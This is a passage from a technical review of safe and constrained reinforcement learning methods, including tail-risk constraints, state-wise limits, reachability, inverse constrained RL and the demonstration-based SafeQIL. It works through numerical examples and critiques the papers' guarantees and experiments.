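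The paper proves that SRCPO converges to a global optimum, a guarantee that Chow and colleagues' method lacks, but the proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and candidate values. In experiments with simulated robots, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that met their limits in every task. The theory relies on including the accumulated cost in the state, but the experiments removed it to make the comparison fair to algorithms that don't include it. The published training curves show the average cost per step, so they are weak evidence about the tail.

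### Optimising the violation probability directly

An algorithm can also work with the violation probability itself. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the joint chance constraint, where δ now stands for the allowed share of episodes with an unsafe state. The gradient of this probability is

$$\nabla P(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1(\text{safe})\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

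where 1(safe) is 1 if every state of the episode was safe and 0 otherwise. An average over sampled episodes estimates it without bias but with a lot of noise. In a 1,000-step episode, a single yes-or-no result has to serve as feedback on 1,000 actions, most of which had nothing to do with the outcome. Failures are also rare once the policy is fairly good, so many batches contain none.

The usual substitute counts unsafe steps, which gives less noisy feedback but enforces a different constraint. Chen and Paternain propose an intermediate version that checks windows of N + 1 consecutive steps:

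$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\ \prod_{u=t-N}^{t}\mathbf 1(s_u\ \text{safe})\Big]\ \ge\ T+1-N-\delta.$$

The left-hand side counts safe steps when N = 0 and equals the probability of a fully safe episode when N = T. Any policy that meets the inequality is provably safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for any N.

But an intermediate N can make this condition stricter than counting steps. If each window covers 11 steps, one unsafe step in the middle of a long episode makes 11 windows unsafe, so the expected number of unsafe windows is 11 times the expected number of unsafe steps. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this problem by using the windows only to reward the agent for safe stretches, and it adjusts that reward according to the share of episodes that were safe throughout. In six simulated tasks with a ball and a car, it balanced reward and safety better than either extreme of N.

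### Policies that each limit still accepts

The constraints allow different kinds of bad episodes, even when the algorithm estimates everything correctly. In the table, the limit is 100 and ε is 5%.

| What the method limits | A policy that it accepts |
|---|---|
| Cantelli bound (VaR-CPO) | 0.1% of episodes cost 645, the rest 12.2 |
| CVaR | 1% cost 500, the rest nothing |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 1% cost 950, the rest nothing |
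| Violation probability | 5% cost 1,000, the rest nothing |

VaR-CPO's bound is the strictest of the four, but it still allows sufficiently rare episodes to cost more than six times the limit. A CVaR constraint lets the lower-cost episodes in the worst 5% offset the most expensive ones. Putting half the weight on the mean lets the other 95% of episodes offset them too, which permits even higher-cost failures. A limit on the violation probability ignores the size of the failures, but it is the only one of the four that never rejects a policy with an acceptable violation probability.

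### Learning the constraint in a random environment

All of these algorithms receive the true cost. An agent that has to infer the cost from demonstrations faces two kinds of uncertainty, which Xu and Liu (2024) treat separately in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment, which remains however much data the agent has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few demonstrations, and more data would reduce it.

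Randomness affects the inferred constraint as well as the policy. In a windy place, a careful expert stays well away from a cliff. A learner that considers only average cost would walk closer to the edge, and it may then attribute the difference to a constraint that forbids the whole strip between the two paths. Xu and Liu's method, UAICRL, therefore trains its policy with a distributional critic for the learned cost, using 64 quantiles, and evaluates actions by their effect on the CVaR.

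In the algorithm as printed, the multiplier rises or falls with the average learned cost rather than the CVaR. The CVaR therefore determines which actions the agent treats as high-cost, but not how heavily it weighs cost against reward.

To measure the lack of data, UAICRL randomly switches off parts of the constraint network, which yields many slightly different versions of it. For an unfamiliar episode τ, it uses the mutual information between the network's parameters ω and the label Φ ("feasible" or "infeasible"):

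$$I(\omega;\Phi\,|\,\tau)\approx H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big]-\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m].$$

Here p_m is the probability that version m assigns to "feasible", and H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. If every version gives 0.5, the case is borderline under all of them, so both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero. If half give 0.01 and half give 0.99, the average is still 0.5, but each version's prediction is nearly certain, so the difference is 0.92 bits.

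UAICRL then tries to reduce this quantity by generating more training episodes. One generator is trained on the expert's recordings and another on the current policy's, and each new episode takes the label of its source. In the grid worlds, this removed some of the unnecessary restrictions that an ordinary ICRL method had inferred. The correction therefore loosens the constraint, whereas the confidence-aware method in the previous section tightens it when data are scarce. Nobody checks the generated "expert" episodes, so one that passes through a real hazard would train the network to treat the hazard as safe.

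In three 7 × 7 grid worlds where a random action replaced the agent's choice 1% of the time, UAICRL broke the true constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of episodes. The best of four other methods broke it in 33%, 19% and 45%. Xu and Liu also tested five simulated robots with random noise in their movements, using four seeds. The second column below gives the share of outcomes that UAICRL averaged to compute CVaR.

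| Robot | CVaR averages over the worst | UAICRL violation rate | Lowest rate among four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 25% | 7% | 29% |
| Pendulum | 25% | 52% | 87% |
| Ant | 95% | 42% | 29% |
| Walker | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | 95% | 86% | 88% |

An average over the worst 95% is almost the ordinary mean. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes WCSAC as "almost risk-neutral" even at 90%. So UAICRL meaningfully limited the tail only for Half-Cheetah and Pendulum, which are also the two robots whose violations fell substantially. Five tasks are too few to show that limiting the tail caused the drop, particularly as Swimmer was difficult for every method and no method had any violations with Walker. UAICRL did earn the highest reward before a first violation on all five robots.

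A separate test gave the agents the true constraint, which removed inference errors. Limiting the CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes usually led to fewer violations than limiting the mean, though it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward.

The survey by Liu and colleagues, from the same year, still described the effect of limited demonstrations as a critical problem for ICRL. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed one part of the problem at a time. VaR-CPO and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* deal with the tail of a known cost. *BCPPO* (2026) adds a training signal based on disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which, according to the paper, is not a strict guarantee about tail risk. PbCRL and TraCeS learn the constraint, but neither limits the cost of the worst episodes.

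## Limiting cost state by state when the cost is known

The limits discussed so far pool episodes from all starting states, so a policy can meet them and still be unsafe from some of those states. Researchers use "state-wise safety" for two requirements meant to rule this out. One limits the cost of every step, and the other limits the expected total cost from every starting state.

### Two floors

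Suppose the Goal task has a cost limit of 25, and half of its episodes start on a clear floor and half on a crowded one. On the crowded floor, the robot can drive fast or carefully.

| Floor | Driving | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Crowded | Fast | 10 | 50 |
| Crowded | Careful | 6 | 10 |

A robot that always drives fast has a mean cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25, which meets the limit. But its expected cost on the crowded floor is 50, twice the limit.

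Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, therefore apply the limit to each starting state s separately:

$$v_C^\pi(s)\le d\quad\text{for every feasible starting state } s.$$

Here v_C^π(s) is the expected total cost of an episode that starts in s, and a state is feasible if at least one policy meets the limit from it. The robot can now drive fast in at most 37.5% of episodes on the crowded floor, because 0.375 × 50 + 0.625 × 10 = 25. The requirement stops a safe floor from compensating for a dangerous one, but a low-cost episode can still compensate for a high-cost one on the same floor.

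### A separate price for each state

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, replaces the single Lagrange multiplier λ with a function λ(s):

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[v^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\,(v_C^\pi(s)-d)\big],$$

where v^π(s) is the expected reward from s and the average runs over starting states. On the clear floor the limit makes no difference, so the price of cost falls to zero. On the crowded floor it settles at 0.1, where fast driving (10 − 0.1 × 50) and careful driving (6 − 0.1 × 10) are both worth 5. A single price for both floors would be zero, because the robot that always drives fast already meets the mean limit.

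If there is a third floor where every route has a cost of at least 40, each update raises that floor's Lagrange multiplier by at least 15 times the step size, and the multiplier never converges. Ma and colleagues use this to recognise infeasible states, treating any multiplier above 2 as infinite in their experiments. In one episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks surrounded the robot. The robot turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks moved away.

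In a continuous environment, a neural network has to represent the multiplier λ(s), so updating it for one state also changes it for others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports severe oscillations when such networks learn by the usual multiplier update. Its method instead trains the network by regression towards target multipliers, and the paper proves that the multipliers converge.

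FAC's guarantee assumes strong duality, meaning that the problem with Lagrange multipliers has the same optimum as the original one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that strong duality may fail in complex environments. They also prove, under strong convexity assumptions, that state-by-state limits allow at least as much reward as a mean limit. When all starting states are feasible, state-by-state limits can't allow more, since any policy that meets the limit from every state also meets it on average. In the example with two floors, where the convexity assumptions don't hold, the best mean reward drops from 10 under the mean limit to 8.75 under state-by-state limits.

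In Safety Gym's Car-Goal task, the limit allowed up to 10% of steps to be unsafe. The first and last columns below show averages over five seeds, and the middle column counts the test episodes in which more than 10% of steps were unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 6.1% | 8 | 7.5 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 9.8% | 47 | 11.0 |
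| TRPO with a multiplier | 12.3% | 69 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 16.7% | 77 | 18.6 |

PPO met the mean limit, but almost half of its test episodes exceeded 10%. FAC had far fewer such episodes, but its mean was also well below the limit. Comparing FAC with PPO trained to a limit of about 6% would show how much of the difference comes from using a separate multiplier for each state. FAC also builds on a different training algorithm from the other three methods, which could affect both safety and reward.

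### The highest cost in an episode

Limiting the cost of every step requires a separate constraint for each step, and the problem becomes much harder to solve directly as episodes get longer. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace these constraints with a single one on the highest step cost in the episode. If the highest cost stays at or below the limit w, every other step's cost does too.

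A maximum is not a sum, so an ordinary cost critic can't estimate it. Their algorithm, SCPO, solves this by adding the highest cost so far, M_t, to the state, much as methods that estimate variance add the accumulated cost. It then counts only increases in the maximum:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big]\le w.$$

For step costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the highest cost so far increases by 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. These increases add up to 0.9, the highest step cost.

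The constraint still averages the highest cost over episodes. If each step costs 0 or 1, the highest cost is 1 in episodes with at least one unsafe step and 0 in all others, so its average equals the probability of an unsafe episode. Setting w to 5% then gives the joint chance constraint from the section on average limits. With other costs, the average doesn't determine how often violations occur. An average of 0.05 could mean that 5% of episodes reach a cost of 1 or that 0.5% reach a cost of 10.

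SCPO changes the policy in small steps, as CPO does, and accepts a new policy only if

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}[A_D]+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}\ \le\ w.$$

J_D(π_k) is the old policy's average maximum, and the second term is the estimated change from choosing actions with the new policy. The third term is a safety margin that accounts for the new policy also visiting different states. Here H is the episode length, ε_D is the largest expected change at any state, and δ caps the difference between the two policies. With H = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 142 times ε_D, so an ε_D of 0.001 adds 0.14.

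Zhao and colleagues prove that the left-hand side is never below the new policy's true average maximum. Every policy that passes the test, including those produced during training, therefore meets the limit on average. But with a limit of zero, which they used in all their experiments, a policy can pass only if it never incurs any cost. When no suitable update exists, SCPO takes a recovery step that only tries to reduce the cost, and the guarantee does not cover that step.

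A limit of zero also makes the comparison with other methods harder to interpret. At zero, SCPO's constraint allows the same policies as a limit on the mean total, as with the zero limits in the section on average limits. Its lower costs in these experiments therefore come from how it trains, not from a stricter constraint.

In a task where the Point robot must avoid eight hazards, the true average maximum ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 during training. Apart from a brief overlap at the start, SCPO's estimated upper bound stayed about 0.001 above the true value. The bound was therefore tight, although the policies did not quite reach the limit of zero. In a task with a walking humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step of all the methods but a higher total cost than several of them, because it took longer detours around the hazards and its episodes had more steps.

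### From the average to a high probability

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend SCPO so that it also takes account of how much the highest cost varies between episodes. Their algorithm, ASCPO, requires

$$E+kV\le w,$$

where E and V are the mean and variance of the highest step cost and k is a number that the designer chooses. Cantelli's inequality, from the previous section, shows what this guarantees. The probability that the highest cost reaches E + kV is at most

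$$\frac{V}{V+(kV)^2}=\frac{1}{1+k^2V}.$$

The confidence therefore depends on the policy's variance. ASCPO's theorem assumes that every policy's variance is at least some positive number V_min, which gives a confidence of 1 − 1/(1 + k²V_min). If V_min is 0.01, 95% confidence requires k = 43.6.

| Variance V | Margin kV | Margin in standard deviations | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 3.92 | 13.1 | 99.4% |
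| 0.01 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.44 | 16% |

The last row violates the assumption, and the confidence drops sharply. This is a problem because training should make behaviour more consistent, and a perfectly safe policy, whose highest cost is zero in every episode, has no variance. VaR-CPO avoids this by using the standard deviation instead of the variance.

The practical version of ASCPO also departs from the theory. Zhao and colleagues treat two quantities in the bound as settings to tune, and replace some maxima over states with averages to make training more stable. The theorem covers only the exact update, so the probability that the trained policies achieve has to be measured in tests. Their experiments cover seven robots in 19 set-ups, again with a limit of zero. At that limit, the variance term excludes no policy that the mean alone would allow, though it may still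 help during training.

### States from which it is too late

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If it is 30 metres from a wall at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Reachability analysis identifies such states by working backwards from the failure. In a deterministic environment, the lowest achievable value of the highest future cost satisfies

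$$V(s)=\max\Big\{c(s),\ \min_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where s′ is the state that follows action a. With a cost of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, V is 1 at 30 metres and 0 at 50.

This is the same quantity that SCPO limits, except that V(s) assumes the safest possible policy. Zhao and colleagues prefer the sum of increases because it lets them bound the error after a policy update. They know of no reachability-based reinforcement-learning method with such a bound.

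In a random environment, even the safest policy may have some chance of reaching an unsafe state. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai et al., 2023) presents RESPO, a method that estimates this chance, φ*(s), from each state s. For any fixed policy, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 if the agent is already in one. Otherwise, it is the average of the probabilities from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. If each of two remaining steps has a 10% risk, the total probability is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

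RESPO then divides its attention between reward and safety according to φ*:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[(1-\phi^*(s))\,v^\pi(s)-\phi^*(s)\,v_C^\pi(s)\big],$$

with the additional requirement that the agent incurs no future cost with probability 1 − φ*(s). Suppose a driver on an icy road has an unavoidable 20% chance of skidding into a barrier. A policy with an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4 then scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. Where failure is certain, only the cost counts, so the agent tries to limit the damage and return to safety if it can. A limit on mean cost gives no such instruction for individual states.

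The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy if the estimate of φ changes more slowly than the policy. However, the multiplier is finite, which limits how closely φ can approach its value under the safest policy. RESPO handled moving obstacles in Safety Gym and a tunnel with several drones, where it ranked hard constraints above soft ones.

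### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

Reachability asks whether an agent can still avoid failure, and a limit on total cost raises the same question about its budget. The section on average limits showed that an agent without a record of its past costs may have to give up a lot of reward. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and trains for an almost-sure limit. Without discounting, the budget as a share of the limit d and the modified reward are

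$$z_0=1,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d},\qquad \tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_{t+1}\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where n is a large penalty. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so any standard algorithm can solve it.

The frozen lake shows the benefit of keeping track of past costs. Suppose each ice tile now earns a bonus of 1 because it is faster, and the total cost must never exceed 21. One slip costs 10.5, including the tile itself, and five snow tiles cost 10, so an agent that ignores its past costs can safely plan only one ice tile. An agent that knows its remaining budget can stay on the ice until it slips and then switch to snow. Its total cost never exceeds 20.5, and it crosses 4.7 ice tiles on average.

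The penalty n has to be large enough to deter the agent from taking risks. Suppose the agent has already slipped and is about to cross the last tile, where another slip would exceed the budget. Counting only the bonus and the penalty, ice is worth 0.9 − 0.1n and snow is worth nothing, so the agent takes the risk if n is below 9. If the chance of a slip were 0.1%, n would have to be at least 999. No finite penalty prevents every gamble in every environment, so an almost-sure guarantee needs either an infinite penalty or knowledge of how rare the failures can be.

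One trained policy can work with several budgets. The starting budget is part of the state, so training can vary it at random, and the user can choose a value afterwards. According to the paper, the method does not prevent violations during training.

### Guarantees during and after training

The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes safety during training from safety after training has converged. The five methods differ on this and on how strict their limits are.

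| Method | Guarantee | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| SCPO | The highest step cost meets the limit on average | After every update that passes the exact test |
| ASCPO | The highest step cost meets the limit with a chosen probability | The same, if the variance is at least V_min |
| FAC | The expected total cost meets the limit from every feasible start | At the optimum, under strong duality |
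| RESPO | No future violation, except with the unavoidable probability | At convergence, as far as the multiplier allows |
| Sauté RL | The total cost meets the limit with probability one | At the optimum, with a sufficient penalty |

None of these methods guarantees that the agent will stay within the limit while it learns. Zhao and colleagues regard such a guarantee as impossible without prior knowledge of how actions change the state (the dynamics). Most of these methods are model-free, meaning they learn by trial and error without that knowledge.

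An agent that knows the cost function exactly may still be unable to avoid a costly state if it doesn't know which action leads there. For example, a car is heading for a wall with a gap on the left and is too close to stop. The agent knows that hitting the wall is costly, but it has never used the steering, which may be wired correctly or in reverse. If it steers left with probability p, it crashes with probability 1 − p when the wiring is correct and p when it is reversed. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, and no learning algorithm can avoid this, because it has no data before the first turn to show how the steering is wired.

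The agent could have tested the steering in an empty car park, but only if it already knew that the car park was safe. Zhao and colleagues list other kinds of prior knowledge that can serve the same purpose: equations of motion, a simulator that the agent can query, and a bound on how sharply the dynamics can change between neighbouring states.

*Learn With Imagination* (2023) aims for zero violations during training by replacing each unsafe action with a safe one before the robot carries it out. This filter is absent in the final evaluation, so the agent also has to reduce the "imaginary" violations that its original actions would have caused. Such a filter depends on accurate predictions, and in SCPO's experiments, two methods that corrected actions with a learned safety model failed to bring the cost close to zero.

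Other methods make violations less frequent without ruling them out. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget during training. For instance, if the real limit is 25 and the agent starts with a budget of 5, it can exceed that budget by 20 before it breaks the limit.

### When the constraint is learned

State-by-state limits require the cost to be right in each state, whereas errors can cancel out under a mean limit. Suppose a learned cost function swaps the costs of the two floors in the earlier example. The robot that always drives fast still has a mean learned cost of 25, which is correct. But with a separate limit for each floor, the robot would drive carefully on the clear floor and fast on the crowded one. A learned constraint also makes a very high Lagrange multiplier in FAC ambiguous, because the state may be infeasible or the constraint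 may be too strict there.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that ICRL, which learns constraints from demonstrations, recovers the backward reachable tube. This tube includes the failure set, such as positions inside the wall, and all states from which failure is unavoidable.

A driver with brakes of 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a driver who never hits the wall is also never 30 metres from it and heading towards it at that speed. In general, a policy avoids the failure set exactly when it avoids the whole tube, which contains the failure set and every state from which failure is unavoidable. The two constraints therefore have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations cannot show which one the expert was following.

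ICRL ends up with the tube because, as the section on learned constraints explained, it tends to forbid states that the expert never visits. In the first round, the best classifier for telling the learner's states from the expert's is

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, ĉ is 0.69. If the expert never visits it, ĉ is infinite, and the state counts as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a single exact round recovers the tube, provided that the expert visits every state outside it.

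That condition is hard to meet. The single demonstration on the five-by-five board falls far short of it, and even with demonstrations of many tasks, any gap in coverage makes the learned set larger than the tube.

Qadri and colleagues tested their result with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. The team collected about 200 demonstrations for each version, ran five rounds of ICRL and compared the learned constraints with tubes computed numerically. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the learned constraint resembled the tube for both cars. The team attributes the remaining errors to start and goal positions that the demonstrations did not cover.

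Learning the tube is useful within the same environment because the agent can avoid the wall by staying out of the forbidden states, without working out when it has to brake. Moving the constraint to another car is riskier. If the demonstrations came from the car that brakes at 5 m/s², as in the table, the learned constraint forbids being within 40 metres of the wall at 20 m/s.

| New car's brakes | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Distance at which the constraint forbids 20 m/s |
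|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 40 m |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 40 m |

The car with better brakes has to slow down earlier than necessary. The car with worse brakes gets into danger if its controller checks only whether the current state is allowed. At 60 metres the constraint permits a speed of 20 m/s, but the car can no longer stop in time. An agent that plans with its own dynamics would brake at 80 metres to avoid entering the forbidden states later.

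Qadri and colleagues analyse only agents that plan in this way. For these agents, the main problem with transfer is excessive caution, which can occur even when the new system is less agile than the old one. Sometimes no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint.

As a possible remedy, they suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. With demonstrations from cars with brakes of 5 and 10 m/s², the forbidden distance from the wall at 20 m/s shrinks to 20 metres. But if any of the learned constraints misses a real hazard, the combined constraint misses it too.

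## Bounding the value of unfamiliar states from demonstrations

SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, lowers the estimated value of states that look unlike the demonstrated ones, so the agent has less reason to go there. As in the ICRL methods in the earlier sections, the agent never observes a cost, but unlike those methods, SafeQIL does not infer a constraint.

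SafeQIL assigns values to single steps, so that an action leading back to safety gets a higher value than one leading further away. This avoids the problem with whole-episode costs described in the opening section.

### How familiar a state looks

SafeQIL extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with critics that estimate Q-values. SAC also rewards randomness in the policy, with weight α, so the ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Lowering an action's Q-value by α divides its probability relative to the other actions by about 2.7.

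Another network, the discriminator, gives each state s a familiarity score φ(s) between 0 and 1. It trains on equal numbers of states from the demonstrations and from the agent's own past steps, and it learns to give high scores to demonstrated states and low scores to the agent's. If nothing else influenced its training, the best possible score would be

$$\phi(s)=\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_E(s)+\rho_A(s)},$$

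where ρ_E and ρ_A are how often the state occurs in the demonstrations and in the agent's past steps. A state that the agent visits twice as often as the demonstrators scores 1/3, and one that no demonstrator visited scores 0. The first round of ICRL, as the previous section described it, depends on the same ratio. A safe corner of the floor that no demonstrator happened to enter therefore scores as low as a hazard. If the agent imitated the demonstrators perfectly, every state would score 0.5, because nothing would distinguish its states from theirs.

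SafeQIL adds a gradient penalty, which pushes the slope of φ towards 1 between demonstrated states and those the agent visits. Papadopoulos and Vouros found that the penalty's weight was the most important setting and tuned it separately for each task.

The φ here scores only states, whereas the φ in ICRL also scores actions. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard, where the demonstrators also drove, and steers into the hazard. The edge is a familiar state, so the robot receives the normal reward for that step. It receives the penalty one step later, once it is inside the hazard, and the Q-value of steering into the hazard includes that penalty.

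### A reward that depends on familiarity

At each step, SafeQIL combines the task reward r_d with a penalty for unfamiliar states:

$$R=\phi(s)\,r_d(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

The logarithm is zero for a score of 1 and falls without limit as the score approaches 0. The following values assume a task reward of 0.03 per step, close to what unconstrained SAC averaged in the Goal task.

| Familiarity φ | Penalty log φ | Combined reward R |
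|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.07 |

With rewards this small, familiarity matters far more than progress towards the goal. A single step at a score of 0.5 cancels the reward from eleven ordinary steps. The agent still has some reason to leave the demonstrated route if the unfamiliar stretch is short and the gain beyond it is large.

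SafeQIL thus learns a penalty, which, as the opening section described, may stop working where the alternatives earn different rewards. Papadopoulos and Vouros distinguish their approach from reward shaping, in which designers already know the cost function and subtract it from the reward.

### From a demonstrated step to an upper bound

The combined reward alone might not prevent the critics from overestimating the value of an unfamiliar state, so SafeQIL also compares their estimate for such a state with the value of a demonstrated step.

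1. Take a state from the agent's past steps and retrieve a similar one from the demonstrations.
2. Look up what the demonstrator earned there and which state and action came next.
3. Compute the bound from the demonstrator's reward r* and the estimated value of the next demonstrated step:

$$\hat Q=r^*+\gamma\,Q(s'^*,a'^*).$$

4. Penalise the critic if its estimate for the agent's step exceeds this bound:

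$$\big(\max(Q,\hat Q)-\hat Q\big)^2.$$

If the demonstrated reward is 1, the next step is worth 8.08 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 9. An estimate of 12 then incurs a penalty of (12 − 9)² = 9, and an estimate of 7 incurs none. The bound is the same for every action in that state, so it mainly affects earlier decisions, when the agent chooses whether to enter the state.

The retrieval step compares states by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. As printed, the formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest similarity to the agent's current state. Suppose a state consists of the distance to a hazard in metres and the speed in metres per second, and the agent is at (2, 4). A demonstrated state at (1, 1.5) has a similarity of 0.99 and one at (2, 0) has a similarity of 0.45, so the printed formula would retrieve (2, 0),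 where the robot is standing still.

Papadopoulos and Vouros call the retrieved state the "closest" one, so they probably meant the one with the highest similarity. But the same formula appears in both the conference paper and the longer version with appendices, and neither shows which rule the released code applies. If the code follows the printed formula, the published results come from bounds based on unrelated situations.

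Even the intended rule can select a poor match, because cosine similarity ignores the size of the numbers. A demonstrated state at (1, 2) has a similarity of 1 to the agent's state at (2, 4). With brakes of 2 m/s², the demonstrator can just stop in the one metre available, but the agent needs four metres and has only two. Papadopoulos and Vouros list this simple retrieval as a limitation of the method and suggest learning a better similarity measure.

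### How the loss terms fit together

The critics minimise a sum of four terms. Three of them use the agent's own steps:

| Term | What it compares the estimate with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | The value of the retrieved demonstrated step, if the estimate is higher | 1 − φ |
| Out-of-distribution | The penalty log φ plus the discounted value of the next state | 1 − φ |
| SAC | The task reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with SAC's bonus for randomness | φ |

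The fourth term, the demonstration term, uses recorded steps to train the critics to predict what a demonstrator earns by continuing as recorded. It always has full weight. The out-of-distribution and SAC terms together produce the combined reward, because a weighted sum of two squared errors is smallest at the weighted average of the two targets.

The upper bound is a soft one. Suppose a state has a φ of 0.2, the other terms alone would settle on an estimate of 12, and the bound is 9. With those targets fixed, the sum of the terms is smallest where

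$$(Q-12)+0.8\,(Q-9)=0,$$

which gives Q = 10.7. Even if φ were almost zero, the estimate would stop at 10.5. For one state considered separately, the term can therefore remove at most half of the excess over the bound. In training, the targets also move as the values of later states fall, so the total effect may be larger.

The agent collects a million steps, one at a time. After each step, SafeQIL updates the discriminator, the critics and the policy, using 256 of the agent's steps and 256 demonstrated ones. To limit overestimation, it trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values when it computes a target, as is standard in SAC.

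None of this limits cost, because the state-specific bound applies to an estimated value that combines expected reward and familiarity. An unfamiliar state with a bound of 9 may be a harmless part of the floor or the middle of a hazard. Training also doesn't use a cost limit, so a user who can accept a mean cost of 25 but not 50 has no way to specify this. The user would have to test the finished policy separately against every limit in the earlier sections, from the mean to the almost-sure constraint.

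### Testing the theorem

Papadopoulos and Vouros support the upper bound with a theorem. It assumes that the familiarity score is either 0 or 1, that task rewards are never negative and that the safety reward is never positive. For any policy π and any step outside the demonstration support, it claims that

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\ \le\ \min_{(s^d,a^d)} Q^{\pi_d}(s^d,a^d),$$

where π_d is the demonstrated policy. The formula takes the minimum over all demonstrated steps, but the accompanying text describes s^d as the closest demonstrated states that the agent can reach later. These two descriptions lead to different results.

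Suppose an agent takes one unfamiliar step with a penalty of 1 and then follows a demonstration for its last eight steps, each with a reward of 1 and no discounting. The unfamiliar step has a value of −1 + 8 = 7. The first demonstrated step has a value of 8, the next 7, and the last 1. The minimum over all demonstrated steps is therefore at most 1, which is less than 7, so the theorem's formula is false as written. If s^d is instead the first demonstrated step that the agent reaches, the bound becomes 7 ≤ 8, which is true.

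The error is in the last line of the proof. The proof first shows that the unfamiliar step is worth at most the lowest demonstrated reward plus the value of the next step, which is 1 + 8 = 9 here. The last line instead gives the bound as the lowest demonstrated value, which is 1.

The claim holds only if it means that reaching a demonstrated step through unfamiliar ones is never worth more than starting there. Even then, the demonstrators must act optimally from that step on, as the proof assumes. If the agent could combine parts of two demonstrations to earn 12 from a step where the demonstrator earns 8, the unfamiliar step before it would be worth 11, more than the demonstrator's 8.

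In a random environment, the claim holds only for the average of the demonstrated steps that the agent might reach. An agent that is equally likely to land on a step worth 8 or one worth 2 has an expected value of −1 + 5 = 4, which is more than 2.

The theorem's assumption about rewards also matters more than Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest. The Goal task violates it because the reward is negative whenever the robot moves away from the goal. Adding a constant to every task reward would fix this, but the combined reward weights the task reward by familiarity, so the constant would become a bonus for each familiar step and could change which policy is best.

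A correct upper bound does not by itself keep the agent in familiar states, because the agent compares the options available in its current state. If continuing along the demonstrated route is worth 5 and a shortcut through the unfamiliar step is worth 7, an upper bound of 8 leaves the shortcut's value unchanged, and the agent still prefers it. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to lower the bound below 5, which corresponds to a familiarity score below 5%.

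The algorithm also differs from the theorem. Its familiarity scores lie between 0 and 1, and Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality may then fail, so they enforce it with a penalty. The algorithm takes the bound from a similar demonstrated step, which may not be the first one the agent reaches. If it retrieved the final step of the demonstration in the example, the bound would be 1, and the correct value of 7 would incur a penalty of 36.

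### Staying close to the experts' actions

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, had earlier proposed a method called SCOPIL that also avoids inferring a cost. It maximises task reward and randomness while keeping the policy close to the demonstrated one. Ignoring a correction for randomness, the constraint is

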